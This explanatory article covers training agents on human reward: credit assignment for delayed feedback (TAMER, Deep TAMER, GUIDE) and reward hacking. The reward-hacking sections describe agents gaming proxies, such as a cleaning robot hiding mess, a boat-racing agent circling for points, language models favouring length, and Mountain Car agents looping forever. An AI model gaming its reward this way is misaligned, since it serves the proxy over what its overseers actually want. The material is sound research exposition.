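# Training agents on human reward: credit assignment and reward hacking

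## What it means to train an agent on human reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Actions that lead to higher reward become more likely, and over many attempts the agent settles into the most rewarding behaviour it has found. In many textbook cases the reward comes from the task itself, such as the score of a game. Human reward is a positive or negative signal that a person gives the agent about its behaviour. Researchers have used people's judgements to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

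The method is limited because the agent may fail to connect a reward with the action that earned it, and may find ways to collect reward without doing what the person wanted.

### A robot and two keys

In a simple example, a trainer watches a robot on a five-by-five grid with a goal in one corner. The trainer can press a reward key, which sends the robot +1, or a punish key, which sends −1. If the trainer presses neither, the robot receives 0. Nobody has programmed the goal into the robot, so it has only these signals to learn from.

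The robot's state is the square it stands on. Its four actions are moving up, down, left and right. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities. An untrained robot might choose each move a quarter of the time. Training changes those probabilities.

Marvin Minsky described almost this arrangement in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). His "Trainer" sends a machine positive or negative signals and needs only to recognise success or failure, without knowing how to solve the problem. In the simplest rule he gives, a reward moves the probability of the rewarded action a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and a negative signal moves it the same fraction towards 0. If the fraction is one fifth and the robot's probability of moving right on some square is 0.25, one press of the reward key raises it to 0.40, while one press of the punish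 key lowers it to 0.20.

That rule looks no further than the signal just received. Most reinforcement learning aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward. Suppose the robot steps towards the goal (+1), bumps into a wall (−1) and then reaches the goal (+1). With γ = 0.9 the return is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.91. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and the return is 1.

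The choice of γ matters more if the trainer gives no reward until the robot arrives. The three rewards are then 0, 0 and 1. The return from the first step is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 but 0 at γ = 0, so an agent maximising return with γ = 0 has no reason to take that step.

Almost any policy gets a high return from a square next to the goal, so a high return doesn't show that the robot chose well. The advantage of an action corrects for this by measuring how much better the action is than the current policy's average from the same state. If the current policy averages a return of 0.5 from some square, and moving right leads to 0.7, then moving right has an advantage of +0.2. Moving left, which leads to 0.4, has an advantage of −0.1. Training on advantages makes moving right more likely and moving left less likely, even though both lead to a positive return.

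### Where the reward comes from

The most direct source of human reward is a person pressing keys while the agent acts. The trainer needs no theory of the task and can react to things that nobody foresaw. In TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework, the agent learns to predict the trainer's signals. However, giving reward this way requires the trainer's attention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that some agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so rewarding them directly would take too much human time.

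A computer can apply a designer's reward formula automatically at every step, with very little computation. For the grid, the formula might give +1 for entering the goal square and −0.1 for every other step. This works well where the designer can state exactly what counts as success, as in a board game. It is much less clear what formula over a robot's sensors would describe a properly scrambled egg, an example from Christiano and colleagues. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well under the formula but isn't what the person wanted.

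"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" proposed learning the reward from comparisons. People watched two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements, and the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. These steps ran at the same time, with the agent's latest behaviour supplying new clips and people's new judgements updating the reward model. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks in the study. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward formula.

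Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means collecting people's judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training a policy against that model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models. When RLHF is applied to a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Many RLHF methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate problem, so that one reward covers the whole response, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

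A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the judgements. If the reward model gives option A a total reward of a, and option B a total of b, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. For a = 2 and b = 1 this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until such probabilities agree as closely as possible with what people actually chose. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since a gap in points estimates one player's chance of beating another.

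Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, and a score has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the Bradley–Terry formula as a deliberately minimal model, which can be used without assuming that human values are a single number. The quality of the fit also depends on which pairs people see. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

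Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and it is 0 when they are identical. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of it from the reward because, without this penalty, the policy may drift to outputs that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is working out which earlier actions a reward should strengthen or weaken. The term dates back to Minsky's 1961 article, in which he asks how a machine that wins a game of chess should divide credit for the win among its many internal decisions. Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works if the decisions are sufficiently independent, but Minsky thought machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He quoted Allen Newell, another early AI researcher,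 who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" carries enough information about a whole game to allow any learning in the time available.

The robot on the grid faces a small version of the credit assignment problem when the trainer presses a key only at the goal, because it gets one reward for perhaps a dozen moves. Pressing the key more often creates a different problem. People take time to react, and a fast robot may move another two or three squares before the trainer presses the key, so the reward arrives just after the wrong move.

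Most algorithms use the discount factor to give an action less credit the longer ago it happened. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, explains that time is an imperfect proxy for relevance. If every move in a sequence was necessary for the outcome, each deserves the same credit. Punishment can be misassigned too. When a robot makes nine good moves and then a disastrous one, the punishment also counts against the nine good moves, which slows learning.

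Reward models also face the credit assignment problem. In Christiano and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry formula, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for all its moments. One comparison constrains only the two clips' sums, so the model has to learn from many other comparisons which moment made the person prefer the clip.

### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. The agent is trained on a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended objective, the outcome the designer wants and the standard for judging the finished behaviour. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective.

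Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make more of them. The learning algorithm is working correctly in both cases, because these behaviors do earn the reward. If a formula gives the grid robot +1 for every step nearer the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away, the robot can move back and forth between two squares forever, a loop known as a positive circuit. An agent in a boat-racing game similarly circled for points instead of finishing the race.

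*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as an everyday problem for developers. For example, a language model may learn to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. The book advises logging the real measures of success separately from the training reward, since the policy optimises whatever reward the designer implemented.

Amodei and colleagues traced one source of reward hacking to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may track how much it cleans. But a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour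 it down the drain.

Goodhart's law covers more than one mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term regressional Goodhart for cases where a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, for example, chooses sensibly but not as well as possible. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes the agent outside the range in which the correlation held, where behaviour can be very different. This change is sudden, so it is harder to anticipate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. Over-optimising the measure does nothing for the goal in the weak form of the law and harms it in the strong form.

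However, an agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour in training, and the agents had learned to go right.

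The CoinRun agent's failure is goal misgeneralisation, and the reward helps distinguish it from reward hacking. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on the proxy reward but fails at the intended objective, whereas the CoinRun agent does badly on both once the coin has moved. The two problems also need different fixes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. More varied levels would not have helped if the agents had been rewarded for reaching the wall instead of the coin.

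### How the first problem leads to the second

When a reward is late, sparse or ambiguous, the obvious response is to give the agent a denser, simpler signal to learn from. Minsky already proposed a device that learns which signals have accompanied the Trainer's rewards and issues its own rewards when those signals recur, so that the machine receives some credit for subproblems along the way. He warned that if the learned signals can create further signals, the system's values may drift into what he called a "nonadaptive" condition.

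Amodei and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of the human time each judgement takes. The designer of an office-cleaning robot might want to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designer uses quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These can be made immediately and as often as the agent needs, which makes credit much easier to assign, but the robot can also pass them by hiding the dirt under a rug.

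Like a hand-written reward, a reward model is a proxy for what people want, though a more flexible one. It learns from what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. They also say that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies, and that it naturally provides intermediate rewards. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues lend this some support. On some tasks, agents that learned from human comparisons did better than agents that learned from the task's true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress. But people had to keep providing comparisons during training to prevent the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, which offsets some of the human time a reward model saves.

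## Matching a late reward to the action it was meant for

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that nobody can respond to an agent's action in less than 0.2 seconds. They relied on experiments by W. E. Hockley in which people searched a display, and even the fastest responses slowed as the number of items grew. A trainer watching a busy scene will therefore probably respond later than one watching a simple grid. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives a typical delay of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. An agent that acts 20 times a second takes 4 to 16 actions in that time.

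The simplest method attaches each reward to the agent's latest action. If each action lasts 0.15 seconds, the trainer cannot have been responding to the latest one, because people take at least 0.2 seconds to react and press a key. Crediting the wrong action does no harm while the agent keeps doing the same thing. But suppose a robot drives towards a staircase and then brakes. The trainer punishes it for driving towards the stairs, but the signal arrives while it is braking, so the robot learns to brake less.

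### What an attentive trainer takes over

Knox and Stone argued that an agent with an attentive trainer does not need to divide credit over a whole task. The trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and judge it straight away, so the agent only has to look for the judged action in the short period before the signal.

In their Mountain Car task, for example, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to drive back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. The task's own reward is −1 for every time step, so until the car first reaches the top, good and bad driving earn the same. A trainer who understands momentum can reward the car immediately for backing up the opposite hill, even though this takes it away from the goal.

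The trainer has then done the long-range credit assignment in their head, and the agent depends on them getting it right. A trainer who thought the car should always drive towards the goal would punish it for backing up, and nothing in the human reward would correct that mistake.

Knox and Stone acknowledged that their method might need changes when a trainer can't judge behaviour promptly. The behaviour may be hidden for a while, as when a cleaning robot works in another room, or its results may come late. A trainer may not know whether a bowling throw was good until the pins fall.

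A trainer's silence is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the behaviour was acceptable or that the trainer looked away. Knox and Stone's algorithm makes no update when the trainer sends nothing. This prevents the agent from treating inattention as feedback, but it also means the agent learns nothing from mistakes the trainer missed.

### How TAMER divides the credit

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) has three parts: credit assignment, a model that learns to predict human reward, and a rule for choosing actions (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013, *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*). The agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward in its current state. It ignores later rewards, equivalent to a discount factor of 0, because TAMER treats each human signal as a complete judgement of recent behaviour.

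Credit assignment starts with a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. Let f(x) be its density, where x is the number of seconds between an action and the key press. For a time step that began t₂ seconds before the key press and ended t₁ seconds before it, the credit is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = t₁ to x = t₂

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to something in that step. The credits for all the steps add up to 1 because TAMER assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone recognised that this assumption would sometimes be wrong, but they expected it to do little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

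For Mountain Car, they used steps of about 0.15 seconds and assumed the trainer's delay was spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The probability density is 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that range and 0 outside it. If the trainer presses a key exactly at the end of a step, the credits are as follows.

| Step, counting back | Seconds before the key press | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
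| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0 |

Step 2 gets less credit than steps 3 and 4 because only its earlier part, from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before the key press, is inside the range.

TAMER describes each combination of state and action by a list of numbers called features. In Mountain Car, these measured how close the car's position and speed were to various reference points, so that a lesson from one situation carried over to similar ones. The algorithm multiplies each step's features by its credit and adds them up:

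F = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here f₁ is the feature list for step 1, and so on. The model keeps a weight for each feature, and its prediction is the sum of the weights times the features in F. If the trainer's signal is h, the error is h minus this prediction. Each weight then changes by

step size × error × the matching feature in F

In a simplified case with two features, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, suppose the car pushed left in step 2 and right in steps 3 and 4. F is then 0.25 for left and 0.75 for right. If both weights start at 0, the model predicts 0, so a reward of +1 gives an error of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for left rises by 0.025 and the weight for right by 0.075. The model then predicts 0.25 × 0.025 + 0.75 × 0.075 = 0.0625 for the same behaviour, so another reward of +1 would change the weights slightly less.

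Suppose instead that the trainer's real delay is 0.8 seconds. The action they meant is in step 6, which gets no credit, and the whole reward goes to steps 2, 3 and 4, which came two to four steps later. More training does not average this error away, because the credit always goes to actions that came too late. The error would matter little for a car that keeps pushing the same way for a second or more. It would matter for the robot at the staircase, because its braking regularly follows the mistake that the trainer is punishing, so the braking would be punished instead.

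A wrong estimate of the trainer's delay matters much less in a slower game. Suppose each action lasts one second. If the trainer presses the key at the end of an action, the whole assumed delay range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds falls within that action, so it gets all the credit. This is correct even if the trainer's real delay is 0.8 seconds. If the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds into the next action instead, the new action gets a credit of 0.25 and the previous one 0.75. A trainer with a 0.8-second delay meant the previous action, which still gets most of the credit.

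### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with people who pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. The trainers knew nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of those on each task could not program.

In Tetris, an action was the final placement of a piece, and the agent made fewer than one placement a second, so TAMER could attach each reward to the latest placement without modeling the delay. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The fastest-learning earlier method in the comparison cleared about 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games.

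Slower methods eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate policies by selection, reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing by game 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of their fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Training on human reward therefore produced very fast early learning but a low peak score. The experiment is a weak test of how to handle delayed reward, though, because the game was slow enough to avoid the problem.

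Mountain Car is the better test. Each trainer completed three runs of 20 attempts, and Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice. They compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from the task's own reward. One version was tuned for the first 3 attempts and the other for 20. On average, TAMER agents consistently beat the version tuned for 3 attempts. They beat the version tuned for 20 during the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did.

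Results varied widely between trainers. Agents trained by the best five people consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, so technical training doesn't explain the gap. Differences in reaction time might explain part of it, because the same range of delays, 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, applied to every trainer's rewards. Some of the gap is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers by their results in the same experiment.

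These results show that TAMER can learn quickly even when actions come too fast for a person to label each one. Every Mountain Car agent used the same delay distribution, so we can't tell how much modelling the delay contributed to that success.

### When trainers wait for the result

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple weighted model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, at about 20 time steps a second. The player positions the character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

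The method still calculates each step's credit from a delay distribution but uses it differently. TAMER compares the trainer's signal with one blended prediction for the whole stretch of recent behaviour. Deep TAMER moves the prediction for each step separately towards the signal, by minimising

credit × (predicted reward − actual reward)²

An irrelevant action that happens to precede a reward also gets a higher prediction. But if it precedes punishments just as often, and with the same credit, its prediction settles near 0. The prediction for the action the trainer cares about keeps the same sign, so that action stands out.

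Warnell and colleagues treated the delay as equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds, so each of the trainer's key presses affected about 76 time steps. Trainers gave a signal only about once every 25 steps. To get more out of each signal, the researchers stored all the feedback and trained on samples from it every 10 steps. A separate network, trained beforehand on screens from random play, compressed two game images into 100 numbers.

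Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned no useful policy in the same time. The original TAMER also failed to learn one, probably because its model was too simple to handle images.

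A smaller comparison in the same study gives the most direct evidence that a wrong delay model hurts training. Knox and Stone had suggested a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which rises quickly and then tails off. Its average delay is 0.56 seconds, which is plausible for someone reacting to a visible event. Warnell and colleagues had eight people train Bowling agents with this distribution, and the agents did worse than those trained with the wide, uniform one.

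This was probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell. Their signals typically came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution puts less than 1% of its credit in that period, while the even distribution puts roughly half there. So the serious mistake was to model people's reaction times when the delay came mainly from waiting for the ball. Relying on attentive trainers also has a limit, since they could in principle have judged the throw at once but preferred to see the result.

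The two groups were small, with eight and nine people, and may have differed in skill. The comparison also covers only one game. It supports the claim that a badly placed distribution slows learning, but a designer can't use it to predict how much a given error in the delay will reduce performance.

### Trainers who are late, silent or gone

Simulated trainers let researchers vary one fault at a time. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used programs that gave an agent +1 when it moved closer to a goal and −1 otherwise. The agent had to find the goal in an eight-by-eight maze or, in a taxi game, pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The programs could give feedback late, leave some of it out or stop giving it altogether. The results were averaged over 30 runs.

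The simulated delay was 0 steps for 30% of signals, 1 step for 60% and 2 steps for 10%. Deep TAMER and the new method weren't given these proportions and assigned each of the three possible steps a credit of one third. A simpler method added the feedback to the task reward at the moment it arrived, so it credited the right action for only 30% of signals. This method helped the agent learn faster than the task reward alone when there was no delay, but not when feedback was delayed.

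DQN-TAMER learns two predictions for each action. Q estimates the return from the task's own reward, and H estimates the trainer's immediate response. The agent chooses the action with the largest value of

a × Q + b × H

where a and b set how much each prediction counts. Both start at 1, but b shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so after 10,000 steps it has fallen to about 0.37. The trainer guides the agent's early exploration, and the task's own reward gradually takes over.

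Using the task reward alongside human feedback helped most when the feedback was unreliable. Less frequent feedback slowed every method, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly because it learned only from feedback. When the simulated trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER appeared to stagnate, while DQN-TAMER continued to improve. A designer who has a usable task reward can therefore reduce the damage from poor feedback without knowing exactly which signals were late.

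The experiment tested only a slightly wrong delay model, so it doesn't show that agents tolerate wrong delay models in general. The true delay averaged 0.8 steps and the assumed one averaged 1 step, and the assumed distribution covered every delay that occurred. A person who waits four seconds for the pins to fall creates a much larger error than any of these simulated trainers did.

Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a physical maze using a person's facial expressions. A camera system scored a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or fear as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The robot still learned to navigate the maze. The demonstration included no measured comparison, but it suggests that occasional random errors harm learning less than a delay that consistently moves credit to the next action.

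### Replacing key presses with a continuous rating

Shifting feedback back by a fixed number of steps is simpler than using a distribution. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the most common approach is a single parameter that sets how many past steps the current feedback applies to. COACH, the algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, applies feedback to what happened d steps earlier. It then spreads some of the effect further back with eligibility traces, which are running records in which the weight of each past action fades over time. COACH keeps several traces that fade at different speeds, and the trainer chooses how far back the feedback should reach.

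*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) made a fixed shift more plausible by changing how the trainer gives feedback. The trainer holds a mouse pointer over a scale and moves it as their opinion of the agent changes, instead of deciding when to press a key. The agent gets a rating at every decision, and the researchers assume that the whole stream lags by a constant amount. They moved the ratings back by 2 seconds for Bowling and by 1 second for two maze tasks, a treasure search and a game of hide-and-seek. They chose these values after trying the tasks themselves.

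GUIDE adds each shifted rating to the task's own reward and trains the agent on the sum. Meanwhile, another network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings, and after ten minutes its ratings replace the trainer's. The study recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms, far more than earlier studies of this kind.

In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than the same learning algorithm without a trainer. In the maze tasks, its success rate was up to 30% higher, and it reached the level of the algorithms without a trainer in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, it finished up to 40 percentage points ahead of a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted for these tasks.

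That last difference is weak evidence for the constant shift. GUIDE learned from the task's reward as well as from the trainer, whereas the Deep TAMER version learned only from the trainer. Trainers also gave feedback by moving a pointer for GUIDE but by pressing keys for Deep TAMER. In the maze tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave Deep TAMER a credit window from 0.2 to 1 second, although their own trials suggested that a one-second shift best matched the ratings to the intended actions. If people took about as long to press keys as to move the pointer, many of the actions they meant to rate were at or beyond the edge of that window.

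One delay may also not suit everyone. The participants took six short cognitive tests, including one of how fast they clicked when a screen changed colour. People with faster reactions tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these trainers' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely in this fast-moving game. The correlation can't prove this, since quick people may also judge better, but we would expect it if everyone's ratings were shifted by the same amount. That shift would match every rating from a trainer who needs 1.5 seconds to the wrong half-second of behaviour.

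### Comparisons inside short windows

Even a correctly timed rating may be hard to learn from if the trainer's standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants and found that very similar behaviour often received very different scores at different times. They concluded that people had become more demanding as the agent improved. However, mistimed ratings could produce the same pattern, because the score for one piece of behaviour would be assigned to another.

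The remedy is to compare only moments close together in time. Ten consecutive ratings cover 5 seconds, during which the trainer's standard has probably not changed much. The ten moments form 45 pairs, and in each pair the method treats the higher-rated moment as the one the trainer preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full scale (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), it records no preference. A reward model then learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula and guides the agent after the trainer has left.

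Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each participant. For the 15 participants with the highest cognitive test scores, these models produced better agents than GUIDE did in all three tasks. Removing either the short windows or the allowance for near-ties made the agents worse. But when all 50 participants were included, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure task. Splitting a poor trainer's ratings into many comparisons adds training data without improving the trainer's judgements.

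A second version combined the votes of all 50 reward models on each pair and recorded how strongly they agreed. It performed best both with the top 15 and with the full group. In the two maze tasks, it beat a dense reward that experts designed from distances and explored area. Training a single reward model on everyone's data worked less well in the maze tasks, where people's ratings of similar behaviour conflicted.

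Comparing nearby moments corrects for changes in a person's standard, but not for a wrong assumption about how late they respond. The ratings in the window are half a second apart, so an uncorrected lag of one second shifts every preference by two places. If the agent turns towards the treasure and then away, the late approval may make turning away look better. Voting can reduce errors that differ between people, but if everyone tends to respond later than the method assumes, voting will still credit the wrong moment.

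### Rewards that come early

All these methods assume that feedback follows the behaviour it is about. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people teaching a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it would do next.

Suppose the robot stops between two doors and looks at the left one. The trainer presses the reward key to mean "yes, go through that one". TAMER credits whatever the robot was doing 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which was stopping, so the robot may learn to hesitate in front of doors. A wider window doesn't help, because an action that begins after the key press always gets a credit of 0. Allowing credit for future actions would wrongly reward them whenever the trainer was responding to a past action.

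A key press alone doesn't show whether the trainer meant to reward the last action or encourage the next one. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore modified the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. This is a reason for designers to watch how people use the reward key before fitting a delay to their signals. If half the presses are encouragement for the next action, a single average delay won't be accurate for either use.

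### Choosing how to handle the delay

In a simulation, slowing the task down removes most of the problem. Knox and Stone judged that a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several a second. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* also describes a method that pauses the agent at every step to give the person time to respond. Slowing the task takes more of the trainer's time, since a thousand actions take 2.5 minutes at 0.15 seconds each but more than half an hour at 2 seconds each. It may also change the task, and in helicopter flight it may be impossible.

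If the agent has to act at full speed, the designer can measure each trainer's delay, for example by showing them recordings with obvious mistakes at known times and logging when they press the key. The spread of the delays matters as well as the average. The recordings should come from the task itself, because a simple reaction test would have missed the 2 to 4 seconds that Bowling trainers spent waiting for the pins. Ji and Chen suggest a similar warm-up to find the best comparison window for each person.

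Brain signals might shorten the delay in human feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews work that records electrical activity from a person's scalp. When someone sees an error, the recording typically shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. Using this signal as feedback avoids the time needed to decide and press a key, but other brain activity and noise overlap with it. The signal also can't help when the person doesn't yet know that anything has gone wrong.

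Widening the window is easier, and it makes sense when the trainer's delay varies a lot. In the earlier example with a delay of 0.8 seconds, Deep TAMER's window of 0.2 to 4 seconds would have given the right action some credit. But with steps of 0.15 seconds, that action would get only about 4% of the credit, and the rest would go to the actions around it. To learn which action the trainer meant, the agent needs enough signals and enough variety in what it does before and after that action. If the robot always brakes after driving towards the stairs, a wide window will punish both.

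The last option is to ask people to judge recorded clips, as Christiano and colleagues did. This suits tasks where people want to see the result before judging, such as a bowling throw, as long as the clip shows both the throw and the falling pins. The person can take several seconds to answer without the agent moving on, so reaction time no longer matters. However, the reward model has to divide the credit within each clip.

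## Deciding what a person's reward means

An agent that has matched a reward to the right action still has to interpret the reward. Suppose the trainer presses the reward key as the grid robot steps towards the goal, and the robot receives +1. A learning algorithm can use that number in at least three ways.

The robot can treat the +1 as a quantity to accumulate, like points in a game. As in most reinforcement learning, it then looks for the behaviour with the highest return. This goes wrong if the robot finds a way to keep earning rewards without finishing the task.

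The algorithm can also treat the +1 as a label marking the step as right. The robot then repeats the step whenever it stands on that square, whatever rewards follow. TAMER in effect does this, because it ignores later rewards. The trainer has to label almost every situation, since the robot never learns what the steps are for.

The trainer may instead give a +1 to mean that a step was better than the robot's current behaviour. A trainer might reward a clumsy step early on and punish the same step ten minutes later, when the robot can do better. In that case, the algorithm should use the feedback to adjust the current policy, without storing it as a lasting fact about the step. If the trainer meant the +1 as a label, this approach can strengthen the wrong actions, as a worked example below shows.

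### Why an agent may circle instead of finishing

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studies what happens when an agent accumulates human reward in an episodic task. Such a task ends when the agent reaches the goal, and a new attempt begins. The agent gives its earlier actions no credit for reward in the new attempt.

Knox and Stone observe that trainers give more positive reward than negative. Most tasks also contain loops, in which the agent takes several steps and ends up where it started. If rewards are mostly positive, at least one loop will probably earn more reward than punishment each time round. At γ = 1, repeating that loop forever gives an infinite return. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, so it gives only a finite return, however large the reward for arriving. An agent that maximises return will therefore never go to the goal. They call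 this the positive circuits problem.

A discount factor below 1 makes the loop's return finite, but it may still be higher than the return from finishing. Suppose a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step. The path to the goal takes 19 steps and earns 1 for each, with 10 more on the last step. The returns are

circling forever: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

going to the goal: (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ) + 10γ¹⁸

| Discount factor γ | Circling forever | Going to the goal | What the agent does |
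|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | goes to the goal |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 10.2 | goes to the goal |
| 0.98 | 25.0 | 22.9 | circles |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 25.7 | circles |
| 1 | infinite | 29.0 | circles |

At γ = 0.99 the robot doesn't finish, even though the trainer has done nothing obviously wrong. Every step on the path earns twice as much as an average step in the loop, and arriving earns a large bonus of 10. The bonus would have to be about 40 to make the robot finish, and at γ = 1 no bonus would be enough.

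At γ = 0.7 the bonus hardly matters, because its discounted value from the start of the path is only 10 × 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.016. The robot goes to the goal because the next few steps in that direction give a reward of 1 each and the loop gives 0.5.

### How generous trainers are

To check the first step of the argument, Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Over the whole session, 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

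Knox and Stone then turned the feedback from the 19 Mountain Car trainers into 19 fixed reward models and trained new agents on each one, at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. By the end of training, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. When Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, each car was repeating roughly the same circuit.

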